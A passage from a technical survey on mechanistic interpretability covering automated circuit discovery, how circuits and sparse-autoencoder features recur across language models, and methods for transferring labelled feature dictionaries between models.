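Suppose an edge carries (2, 1) on the clean prompt and (0, 2) on the corrupted one, and the sensitivities are 0.5 and −0.1. The change is (−2, 1), so the estimate is −2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.1) = −1.1. Corrupting this edge should lower the logit difference by about 1.1. The program averages each edge's estimates over many pairs of prompts and keeps the $k$ edges with the largest averages in absolute value as the circuit.

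For 1,000 pairs of prompts, this takes 2,000 forward passes and 1,000 backward passes, however many connections the model has. Testing the 9,504 connections individually on the same prompts would take about 9.5 million forward passes, but would be more accurate. On a task about completing Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects and were often about twice as large as they should have been. The method also fails if the sensitivities are all zero, which happens when the output measure is at its minimum on the clean prompt.

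The ranking can still be good enough to find a circuit. On three tasks with published circuits, edge attribution patching recovered the known edges better overall than ACDC. The published circuits were imperfect, since people had found them by hand. A later version, EAP-IG, calculates the sensitivities at several points between the corrupted and clean values instead of only at the clean one. Tigges and colleagues used it because it finds more faithful circuits with fewer edges.

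Automated circuit discovery takes little enough compute to repeat for every new model. Comparing the results is harder, because the program outputs a list of edges without explaining them. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) identifies this lack of interpretation as the major downside of automated methods. If the stored circuit contains head 9.6 and the new one contains head 14.3, the two lists don't show whether those heads correspond. An analyst still has to run the role tests to find out what each head does.

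*What, Where, and How*, a 2026 study of models that write code, looks for a fixed inventory of concepts in each model and uses it as the common standard for comparing them. The layers that handle code structure were early in a DeepSeek model and late in a Qwen model, so comparing layers by position would have missed the match.

Discovery has one advantage over role matching in that it requires no assumption about how the new model does the task. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a Mamba model with 370 million parameters that moves names one position forward with convolutions and performs the main operations in its 39th layer. The stored role tests do not apply to this model, but a discovery program can still find the important layer.

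The discovered circuit also depends on the exact prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests circuits for the name task in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A circuit found with EAP-IG on sentences that mention the recipient first scored 0.87 on such sentences but 0.54 on those that mention the recipient second. A circuit found on recipient-second sentences scored about the same on both types (0.94 and 0.93). When the original edge attribution patching was used on recipient-first sentences, the circuit's score fell only from 0.96 to 0.86, so part of the apparent difference between prompts comes from the discovery method. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports that even if two circuits contain the same heads, those heads can carry different signals when the sentence structure or language changes.

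### Consistency and specificity

A circuit entry is useful only if the model uses much the same components each time it does the task, and if those components distinguish the task from others. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (preprint, May 2026), Li and Subramani call these properties consistency and specificity, and measure them separately. Their study covers seven models from four families (Gemma 2, Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and OLMo-2) and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, the name task, a multiple-choice colour-copying task, and the easy and challenge sets of ARC, which contain school science questions.

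One study used edge attribution patching to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, keeping the top-scoring heads and MLP layers. To measure consistency, it collected the components that occurred in at least 97% of a task's circuits and calculated what share of each prompt's circuit they made up. For example, if six of a circuit's ten components are in the common set, the share is 60%. When circuits consisted of the top 10% of components, the share was 40–70% for most combinations of task and model.

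Ablating these common components usually did more damage than ablating the same number of randomly chosen heads and MLP layers. For addition, once the circuits were large enough, the additional loss was 80% to 100% of the model's original accuracy.

The circuits were not very specific to their tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, ablating the addition circuit lowered accuracy on addition by 99%, but ablating the other tasks' circuits also lowered it by 99% on average. On the ARC challenge set, accuracy fell by 41% when the task's own circuit was ablated and by 40% on average for the other circuits. The difference was larger in Gemma models. In the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, ablating the colour-copying circuit lowered accuracy on that task by 68%, compared with 42% for the other circuits.

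The circuits had such similar effects because they consisted largely of the same components. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of components that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Overlap typically ranged from 0.46 to 0.89 in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, compared with about 0.05 expected by chance. In the Llama model, the circuits for the two ARC sets were identical.

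In a recognition library, this overlap would cause collisions. Suppose a program looks for the addition circuit in a new model and accepts any set of components whose ablation destroys the model's ability to add. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuit for almost any of the other tasks would pass. The program could then attach six different explanations to nearly the same components, with no evidence for choosing among them. Attaching an explanation of addition to components that are also used to answer science questions would be a false match, and a more harmful one than FLIRT's collision between `remove` and `unlink`.

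One safeguard is to ablate the matched components, test both the intended task and unrelated tasks, and accept the match only if performance drops much more on the intended task. The library could also store widely shared components as separate entries that several circuits refer to. In a later revision, Li and Subramani examined the 17 components common to all six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B. Fourteen were MLP layers and three were attention heads, one of them an attention sink. These appear to be general-purpose components.

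Smaller units reduce the collisions, but the resulting circuits vary from prompt to prompt. The revision also built circuits from individual neurons, using two discovery methods. Ablating a task's own neurons lowered its accuracy by 29.4 or 26.8 percentage points more than ablating other tasks' neurons, depending on the method. Circuits for different tasks had almost no neurons in common, except for the two ARC sets. But few neurons recurred across prompts within a task, so a signature made from some prompts would often miss the circuit on others. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder latents in Gemma-2-2B behaved much like the neuron circuits and were only slightly more consistent. Nobody has yet found a unit that makes circuits both distinct between tasks and consistent within a task.

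It is uncertain how far this counts against the indirect-object entry. Li and Subramani treat a circuit as a list of important components, many of them MLP layers, and they use zero ablation, which may overstate how much a task depends on those components. The entry from GPT-2 small contains only attention heads, and specifies what each head attends to and where its output goes. Two circuits with the same heads could still differ in those details. Telling them apart would require checking the details, which takes more work than ranking components.

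### Circuits shared by two vision models

Another approach is to learn, from the start, units that two models share. *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* (Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues, ICML 2026) does this for pairs of large vision models. It builds on cross-layer transcoders, which *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes as relatives of sparse autoencoders. A cross-layer transcoder reads the input to each MLP and uses a small number of active features to predict the outputs of that MLP and later ones, rather than reconstructing its own input as a sparse autoencoder does. Researchers can then trace how features in one layer affect features in the next.

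Thasarathan and colleagues trained one such system across the layers of both models. For each image class, such as "rabbit", they removed the features that contributed little in each model, leaving a circuit in each, and kept the features that appeared in both circuits. A few hundred shared features per pair of models were typically enough to reach 89–98% of the full circuits' classification accuracy in both models. They also transferred a class from one model to the other without further training the second model, which is better evidence of a common mechanism than similar activity would be.

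The two circuits shared features but were not identical. For each pair of models, hundreds more features were available to both but survived in only one model's circuit, because the models weight the same concepts differently. The result shows that common circuits exist, but it does not provide a frozen library for matching a third model, because the researchers train the system on each pair of models.

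For language models, the result is encouraging but indirect. The accuracy figures compare the shared features with the full circuits, so they are little evidence of how well the full circuits represent the original models. In language models, that mismatch can be serious. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that when cross-layer transcoders completely replace a model's MLP activations, the most likely next token stays the same on only about half of prompts from the Pile, a large collection of text.

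Transcoders also leave out much of what matters in the indirect-object circuit. Hanna and colleagues explain that the method takes the model's attention patterns as given when calculating connections between features, so it often misses the features that determine where heads attend. In the sentence about Mary and John, the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend. Two models could therefore share every feature the transcoders find and still direct their attention to "Mary" in different ways.

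## How many neurons and features recur across models

Finding one known circuit in a new model gives little idea of how much of that model a library could cover. To estimate this, researchers take every neuron or feature in one model, find its closest counterpart in another, and count the pairs similar enough to call a match. The share that match ranges from almost none to about three quarters, depending mostly on what they compare and what they accept as a match.

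### Matching units after training

Post-hoc matching compares models that somebody has already trained separately. Researchers run both models on the same text and record the activation of every unit (a neuron or an SAE latent) at every token. For unit $i$ in one model and unit $j$ in the other, they calculate the correlation

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(v_i-\mu_i)(v_j-\mu_j)]}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}$$

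where $v$ is a unit's activation, $\mu$ its mean and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. The models' coordinates don't matter, because the correlation depends only on when and how strongly the units activate. In its simplest form, though, the method needs models that split text into the same tokens.

The researchers then have to pair the units. Suppose two models have three units each, with these correlations, and a match requires at least 0.7:

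| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

If we pair each unit in model A with its most correlated unit in model B, A1 and A2 both pair with B1, A3 pairs with B3, and all three count as matched. Pairing from model B to model A matches only two of three units, because B2 has no correlation above 0.50.

One-to-one matching doesn't allow two units to share a partner. The usual method, the Hungarian algorithm, finds the pairing with the highest total, which here is A1 with B2, A2 with B1, and A3 with B3 (0.50 + 0.85 + 0.90 = 2.25). Two of those pairs reach 0.7. The algorithm doesn't pair A1 with B1, the strongest match in the table, because that would leave A2 with B2 and reduce the total to 2.15.

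Best-partner matching suits a library that only attaches labels. If B1 is a known latent for apostrophes, and A1 and A2 are latents for two different uses of the apostrophe, B1's label is informative about both. But showing that two models have the same set of features requires one-to-one matching, because the best-partner count can be high even when many units in one model share a few partners in the other.

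### Neurons

A count of matches also needs a baseline, because even an unremarkable unit will usually correlate to some degree with at least one of thousands of candidates. Gurnee and colleagues, whose 1–5% figure for neurons is the usual reference point, built their baseline by replacing each layer's neurons with random mixtures of them. The mixtures carry much the same information as the neurons, so a neuron that correlates no better with real neurons than with mixtures has no individual counterpart.

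They ran five GPT-2 models, which differed in their random starting point, on 100 million tokens. For each neuron $i$ in one model, they calculated its excess correlation over the set $M$ of the other four:

$$\text{excess}_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\left(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{m}\right)$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation with a real neuron and $\bar\rho$ is the correlation with a mixture. If a neuron's best partners correlate with it at 0.80 on average and the best mixtures at 0.25, its excess is 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues counted a neuron as universal if its excess was above 0.5. They acknowledged that no threshold is principled.

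In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed. The share was almost the same in Pythia-160M (1.26%) but 4.16% in GPT-2 small, a difference that surprised the researchers. They had chosen models with the same architecture and training data to make agreement as likely as possible, so they expected less agreement between models that differ more. Wang and colleagues later found almost no similarity between the neurons of Pythia-160M and the nearest equivalent units in their Mamba model.

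The neurons that recur seem to matter to the models' performance. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) studied five GPT-2 models and found that ablating their universal neurons significantly increased loss, and that those in the first layer had a disproportionate effect on the output. Universal neurons appeared early in training and became more common, especially in deeper layers. Over 80% of them were still universal at the next stage of training.

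Universal neurons are typically inactive on most text and strongly active on a little of it, as expected if each represents a single feature. Most neurons have a more even spread of activations, which suggests that they mix several features. Two models could therefore have the same features but few matching neurons, because they mix the features differently.

### Features

Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo this mixing, and they produce much higher match rates. Wang and colleagues trained a dictionary of 24,576 latents for each layer of Pythia-160M and of Mamba. On average, Pythia latents had a correlation of 0.74 with their best match in Mamba, and more than 30% had a match above 0.95. Matching latents also tended to be at the same relative depth. For example, a latent from layer 4 of Pythia's 12 would most likely match one from around layer 8 of Mamba's 24. A library could therefore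 search the most likely layers first.

The 0.74 is probably somewhat inflated, because each Pythia latent could be matched to any of about 590,000 Mamba latents, and several could be matched to the same one. Wang and colleagues used the comparison of neurons as their baseline, which does not show how well unrelated latents would correlate after such a large search.

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether matched features also stand in similar relations to one another. If "king" lies close to "queen" in one model's dictionary and far from "emotion", is the same true in the other model's? They compared eight pairs of language models, such as Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, in three steps:

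1. Pair each latent with the one in the other model that correlates with it most strongly.
2. Drop pairs that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs whose most strongly activating tokens have no keyword in common, and pairs that share a partner.
3. Calculate the distances between the remaining features within each model, and correlate one model's distances with the other's.

Similarity was high between the models' middle layers, and well above that of random pairings of the same features. Lan and colleagues removed doubtful pairs before measuring similarity, so their result applies only to features that already had a plausible counterpart and does not show how many features have one.

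### One model, two dictionaries

A latent in one model's SAE may have no match in another model's SAE because the other model lacks the feature, or because the other SAE divided up similar activations differently. Training two SAEs on the same model isolates the second cause, since the underlying activations are then identical.

Wang and colleagues also compared two sets of SAEs trained on the same Pythia model from different starting points, and found an average best correlation of 0.81. The average was 0.76 between two Pythia models with different starting points, and 0.74 between Pythia and Mamba. The correlation with Mamba is 0.26 short of 1, but SAEs trained on the same model already fall 0.19 short. Most of the apparent disagreement between the two architectures therefore seems to come from the SAEs, although the effects of the SAEs and the models may not simply add up, and Mamba's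 extra layers gave each latent twice as many candidate matches.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used a stricter test. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. Because both SAEs were trained on the same layer, their directions share a coordinate system and can be compared by cosine similarity. They matched the latents one-to-one with the Hungarian algorithm, once by the encoder directions, which detect features, and once by the decoder directions, which rebuild the activations. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7.

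Only 42% of latents were shared. Best-partner matching gave almost the same figure, so the method mattered much less here than in the small example above. With nine dictionaries, about 35% of latents still occurred in only one. For an SAE with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% of latents were shared.

Many of the unshared latents were hard to interpret, but some had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary responded to single characters inside longer words. If a library contained the citation latent, an analyst could easily fail to find it in a new SAE, even one trained on the same model.

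Training SAEs from the same random seed can hide how much their features depend on the seed. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose think this probably explains some of the agreement other researchers found between SAEs for adjacent layers.

### The features that fail to recur

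The best reply so far to this result is that the features that don't recur contribute comparatively little. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the initialisation. For each latent in one SAE, it counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that latent's own. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of them. This is much higher than the 42% above, probably in part because the test ignores encoder directions and the dictionaries were half the size.

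About 52% of latents were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Because unstable latents were active on only 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the stable latents still did far more damage to the reconstruction and to the model's next-token predictions.

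Stable and unstable latents also differ in content. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable latents but in only 11% of those of stable ones, which more often mentioned phrases, grammatical roles and broader topics. A library could omit the unstable latents for most purposes, but an analyst looking for a rare trigger, such as a particular string of characters, might need them.

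Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable latents result from an arbitrary choice between sets of directions. They built an artificial dataset with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had their own directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs trained on this data found the 80 almost every time, but the directions they learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many sets of directions in a plane can reconstruct the same data about equally well, so different SAEs learn different sets.

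Something similar may happen in GPT-2. The subspace containing one SAE's unstable latents also accounted well for the unstable latents of other SAEs, and a classifier trained to pick out unstable latents in one dictionary worked about as well on others. If so, a library could store the whole subspace as one entry with a less specific label. However, the subspaces are large, with an effective dimension around 60% of the layer's. A random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of the squared length of a typical direction, so chance alone would produce considerable overlap.

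Stability also helps check labels. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 model with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automatic descriptions of the latents could still score well, but few of the latents were stable. Recording how often each feature reappears would therefore help protect a library against plausible labels for meaningless directions.

### How training affects stability

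The type of SAE makes a large difference. The version described earlier, with ReLU and a penalty on large coefficients, is the most stable. TopK SAEs instead keep a fixed number of the largest activations for each token, JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate activation threshold for each latent, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several limits. Gerasimov and colleagues compared them on the same layer of GPT-2:

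| Type of SAE | Latents active per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

At this level of sparsity, the dictionaries that reconstruct more of the layer are less reproducible. The trade-off isn't strict. A JumpReLU SAE with 93 active latents explained 90.2% of the variance with 3.8% of its latents unstable, compared with 11.8% for a TopK SAE that reconstructed equally well.

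As Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training of their TopK SAEs from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell and then levelled off at about 8%.

In the newest measurement, from October 2026, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*) trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and matched them with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. By 25 million tokens, reconstruction was generally very close to the reference, but the features took longer to converge, so good reconstruction can be a misleading sign that an SAE's features have settled. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B. "Same partner" means that the encoder and decoder matchings agree on a latent's partner, and "strict match" also requires both cosines to exceed 0.7, as in Paulo and Belrose's test.

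| Type of SAE | Training tokens | Same partner | Strict match |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83% | 41% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |

(BatchTopK applies the limit on active latents to a batch of tokens instead of to each token.)

Matchings that agree on a latent's partner are weak evidence that the two latents represent the same feature. In one pair with a moderate cosine similarity, the matchings agreed, but the small SAE's latent responded to medical terms and its partner to mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with a cosine similarity above 0.8, both latents responded to comparatives such as "more than". A library that accepted every partner the matchings agreed on would attach many wrong labels.

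Even the strict figures may be too high for independently trained dictionaries. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the latent has the same number in both dictionaries (2782 and 1507). With thousands of latents, this would be very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same random weights. The figures also don't show how closely two SAEs trained on 500 million tokens would agree, which is the most a smaller SAE could be expected to achieve.

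Ghosh and colleagues also prove that more data would be enough to make the dictionaries converge, provided that training approaches the best possible solution and that this solution is unique apart from the order of the latents. If several dictionaries are equally good, as in the artificial plane above, no amount of data will determine which one training finds.

Several groups have changed how SAEs are trained to make the choice less arbitrary. Gerasimov and colleagues list methods that tie each direction to examples in the data, put the latents in a fixed order of importance, group them by how often they should activate, or train the SAE on text the model itself has generated. Their own method trains several SAEs, pools the latents, removes near-duplicates and uses the most reproducible ones to initialise a new SAE. After brief further training, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance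 as an ordinary one and contained far fewer unstable latents. The drawback is the extra computation needed to train several SAEs.

### Larger dictionaries divide features differently

Dictionaries of different sizes also contain different features because a larger dictionary can split a feature into several narrower ones. A latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text, may become three latents in the larger one, including one for letters and one for digits.

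*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) compared dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents for one layer of GPT-2 small. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 (43%) had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent in the smallest. One of these was a latent for "make sure", whose nearest neighbours had similarities of only about 0.3. Adding such latents to the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstruction, which suggests that the dictionary had missed their information altogether. Adding the others tended to make reconstruction worse, because the dictionary then counted the same information twice.

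Larger dictionaries can also fuse features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary needs six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and a blue square activates two of them. A dictionary with nine latents can instead have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. Training rewards this arrangement because it is sparser, even though the model represents colour and shape separately.

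A signature based on cosine similarity can mislabel a latent that fuses two features. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of equal strength, the "blue square" direction has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ with each of them. This is just above the 0.7 threshold that all these studies use at some point, so a library could label the latent "blue", "square" or both. The label would be partly right, but the latent would not activate for a blue circle. Finding the same latent in several large dictionaries would not rule out this error, since they might all fuse the same two features.

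To measure how common such combinations are, Leask and colleagues trained a small SAE on the decoder directions of a large one. The small SAE split the large one's Einstein latent into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. Overall, it explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size is correct and that researchers should choose one to suit the task. A recognition library's match rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the two SAEs being compared have about the same dictionary size.

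### The platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) gives a broader argument for expecting models to agree. It proposes that images and text are both projections of one underlying reality, and that models will converge on a shared statistical representation of that reality as they grow and train on more varied data.

For its main evidence, "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compares vision models with language models on 1,024 images and their captions. For each image and its caption, the paper finds the ten most similar images according to the vision model and the ten most similar captions according to the language model. The score is the fraction of image-caption pairs that appear in both lists, so three shared pairs give a score of 0.3. More capable language models had higher average scores.

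In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) object that 1,024 items are too few. In a small collection, the nearest neighbours of a photograph of a car may be the only other vehicles, so two models can have the same neighbours without sharing finer distinctions. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the average score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The nearest neighbours in the vision model might now be cars photographed from the same angle, while those in the language model might be captions about the same make of car. When the researchers also increased the number of neighbours as the collection grew, the score stayed steady, so the models do share broad categories.

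They also tested whether the trend with capability had continued. Recent language models that scored higher on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks no longer matched vision models better, although the trend partly held for two older language benchmarks. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that capability and similarity are linked only when similarity is measured by nearest neighbours, and that researchers don't agree on what the models are supposed to be converging to.

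Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) had already challenged part of the evidence in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Koepke and colleagues report that when that paper corrected for similarity expected by chance, most of the evidence for overall convergence disappeared, but the agreement on nearest neighbours remained. They reply that comparing ten neighbours out of about a thousand items is also a coarse measure, so the remaining agreement may again reflect broad categories.

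The dispute is mainly about models trained on different kinds of data, and a library for language models would not depend on its outcome. Pairs trained on the same kind of data still scored 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. In a separate test on detailed image captions, six language models from different families gave closely matching similarities even between captions in the same category, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98.

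Even so, similar geometry doesn't guarantee matching features. Take three features that lie along the axes of a three-dimensional space. A second dictionary might use the directions

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2,2,-1), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1,2,2), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2,-1,2)$$

These are also perpendicular and of length 1, so they describe the same space, and the distances between activations are the same in either set of coordinates. Yet the highest cosine between any direction in one dictionary and any in the other is 0.67, so no feature would match at a threshold of 0.7. Sparsity can favour one set of directions over another, but the experiments with different starting points show that it often doesn't determine a single set. The two SAEs that Paulo and Belrose compared used activations from the same layer of the same model, so the geometry was identical, but they shared only 42% of their latents.

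Agreement in geometry is more useful for a different strategy, which is to map one model's activations into another's coordinates and analyse them with the other model's existing dictionary. If two language models arrange their activations in similar ways, a fairly simple map may be enough. Using one dictionary for both models avoids training a second one and having the two disagree.

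## Reusing a labelled feature dictionary in a new model

An analyst reusing a dictionary has to decide how much to refit. A fine-tuned model may need nothing new, while a model with a different width, tokenizer and training set needs at least a map between its activations and the dictionary. More refitting usually improves the reconstruction, but it doesn't guarantee that the old labels are right. For example, a dictionary could reconstruct the new model's activations accurately even if latent 500 represents apostrophes in the old model and surnames in the new one.

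### An unchanged dictionary on a fine-tuned model

The option that takes the least compute is to run a base model's SAE on its fine-tuned version without changing any weights. This can work because a fine-tuned model inherits the base model's coordinates.

*Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 post by Kissane and colleagues whose title states the finding, "SAEs (usually) transfer between base and chat models". An analyst still has to check whether a particular model is an exception, for example by comparing how much variance the SAE explains in the base and fine-tuned models. If it explains 85% in the base model but only 60% in the fine-tuned one, fine-tuning has probably moved many activations away from the directions in the dictionary.

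A small drop is less informative, because a new feature that is active on one token in 10,000 hardly affects the average, even if it is the one the analyst most needs to know about. A latent can also keep its meaning while its effect changes, for example if fine-tuning teaches a model to refuse requests that it could already recognise as dangerous.

### Stitching two models together

Models of different sizes have different coordinates, so an SAE trained on one model needs a map before it can be used on another. Chen and colleagues use model stitching, which fits a simple map from a layer of one model to a layer of another. They worked with three pairs: Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, and Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. The models in each pair share a tokenizer and belong to the same family, which makes them easier to match than unrelated models.

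Write $h_A$ for the residual stream in the small model and $h_B$ for the stream in the large one, both as row vectors. One map goes up from A to B and the other goes down:

$$\mathcal{T}_\uparrow(h_A) = h_AP_\uparrow + b_\uparrow, \qquad \mathcal{T}_\downarrow(h_B) = h_BP_\downarrow + b_\downarrow$$

These are affine maps, meaning a matrix multiplication followed by a constant shift. Chen and colleagues ran both models on the same web text and trained the maps together to minimise

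$$\lVert \mathcal{T}_\uparrow(h_A) - h_B \rVert^2 + \lVert \mathcal{T}_\downarrow(h_B) - h_A \rVert^2 + \lVert \mathcal{T}_\downarrow(\mathcal{T}_\uparrow(h_A)) - h_A \rVert^2 + \lVert \mathcal{T}_\uparrow(\mathcal{T}_\downarrow(h_B)) - h_B \rVert^2$$

with each term averaged over the stream's dimensions. The last two terms penalise information lost on a round trip.

To use the small model's SAE on the large model, map the stream down, apply the SAE and map the result back up. If the SAE has encoder weights $W_e$ and $b_e$, decoder weights $W_d$ and $b_d$, and activation function $\sigma$, this gives

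$$\hat{h}_B = \sigma\big(h_B\,[P_\downarrow W_e] + [b_\downarrow W_e + b_e]\big)\,[W_dP_\uparrow] + [b_dP_\uparrow + b_\uparrow]$$

The expressions in square brackets are the weights of a new SAE that works directly on the large model. Each latent keeps its index, so it can also keep its label.

The transferred SAE cannot read everything in the large model. Suppose the small model's stream has two numbers, the large model's has three, and the maps pair the small model's two with the large model's first two. No transferred latent can then detect anything stored in the third number. For the GPT-2 pair, the transferred SAE reads from and writes to at most 768 of the large model's 1,024 dimensions.

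Before any further training, the transferred SAEs performed far worse than the originals did in their own models:

| Small model and large model | Variance explained in small model | Variance explained in large model |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M | 83% | 48% |
| GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium | 89% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B | 79% | 58% |

Some of this loss comes from what the small model doesn't represent. Chen and colleagues started a run in GPT-2 small, mapped its residual stream into GPT-2 medium's, and finished the run there. The hybrid's prediction loss was 3.08, compared with 3.07 for GPT-2 small alone and 2.77 for GPT-2 medium. It therefore predicted text about as well as the small model, even though its upper half came from the larger one.

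A transferred SAE is a good starting point for training. In Pythia-160M, an SAE initialised with transferred weights reached about 90% variance explained with 30% to 50% less computation than one initialised with random weights. This figure includes training the maps, which took about 1% as much computation as a full SAE training run. It excludes collecting activations from the two models and training the small model's SAE, so the saving applies only if somebody already has that SAE or wants it anyway. For small dictionaries, training the maps could take more computation than it saves.

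Further training can change what a latent represents. Chen and colleagues found that the decoder directions moved less when training started from a transferred dictionary than from a random one. This is encouraging for reusing labels, but they didn't test the old labels on the retrained latents.

### Which features survive the map

To find out what kinds of feature transfer, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping the structure but changing the meaning. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" could become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". A latent that is active on the last comma of a list would respond to both sentences, so they counted it as structural. A latent for food would respond to only the first, so they counted it as semantic.

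They then estimated how much each latent contributed to the next token's logit in both models and correlated the two contributions. In the GPT-2 pair, structural latents transferred fairly consistently, while semantic latents tended to transfer either very well or very badly. A larger model may represent grammar in much the same way and use its additional dimensions for more specific meanings, though the rewritten sentences were sometimes imperfect and the comparison was only correlational.

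Steering vectors show how uneven the results can be. These are directions that researchers strengthen in the stream to change what the model writes. Chen and colleagues made one for each of 20 European languages in Gemma 2 2B, mapped it into Gemma 2 9B and counted how often the larger model answered English prompts in that language:

| Language | Vector from the 9B model itself | Vector mapped from the 2B model |
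|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| French | 9% | 69% |

Vectors for languages more common in web text tended to transfer better. The maps were probably trained on too little Greek to learn where the larger model represents it. For French, the imported vector worked much better than the large model's own, so the large model's own vector isn't always a reliable standard.

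A transferred latent can also gain a second function. Chen and colleagues found one in GPT-2 small that increases a later head's attention to the first token, which leaves less attention for the rest of the text. After the transfer, it did the same for a head in GPT-2 medium, but they also observed it reducing attention to the first token in that model. A label that mentioned only the first effect would be incomplete for GPT-2 medium.

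### Aligning a new model with a labelled atlas

Atlas-Alignment, which Puri and colleagues proposed in October 2025, requires no SAE for the new model. Its atlas is a dictionary of about 16,000 automatically labelled latents that Google DeepMind trained on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. Puri and colleagues mapped layers of GPT-2, Qwen 2.5, Ministral 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to this atlas. The mapping expresses each neuron or residual stream coordinate of the new model as a weighted mixture of atlas latents.

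These models split text differently, so a token in one may have no exact counterpart in another. Puri and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping only the highest activation of each feature in each passage. This gives a matrix $A_s$ for the new model and a matrix $A_c$ for the atlas, each with one row per passage. They scaled every row to length 1 and looked for the matrix $T$ that solves

$$\min_T \lVert A_s - A_cT^{T} \rVert_F^2 \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad TT^{T} = I$$

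This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem. The constraint lets the map rotate or reflect the space but not stretch some directions and shrink others.

An analyst can then search the new model by concept. A query $q$ has a 1 for every relevant atlas latent and 0 elsewhere. The score of each feature in the new model is the cosine similarity between $q$ and that feature's row in $T$. For example, a query for the atlas latent "Chess-related terminology and figures" led to a neuron in Llama that was highly active on commentary about a chess attack.

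Puri and colleagues tested the maps in two ways, and the results look hard to reconcile. In one test, the average precision was 0.36 to 0.49 in the main results table, compared with 0.046 at random. In the other, the mean reciprocal rank was 0.97 out of 1.

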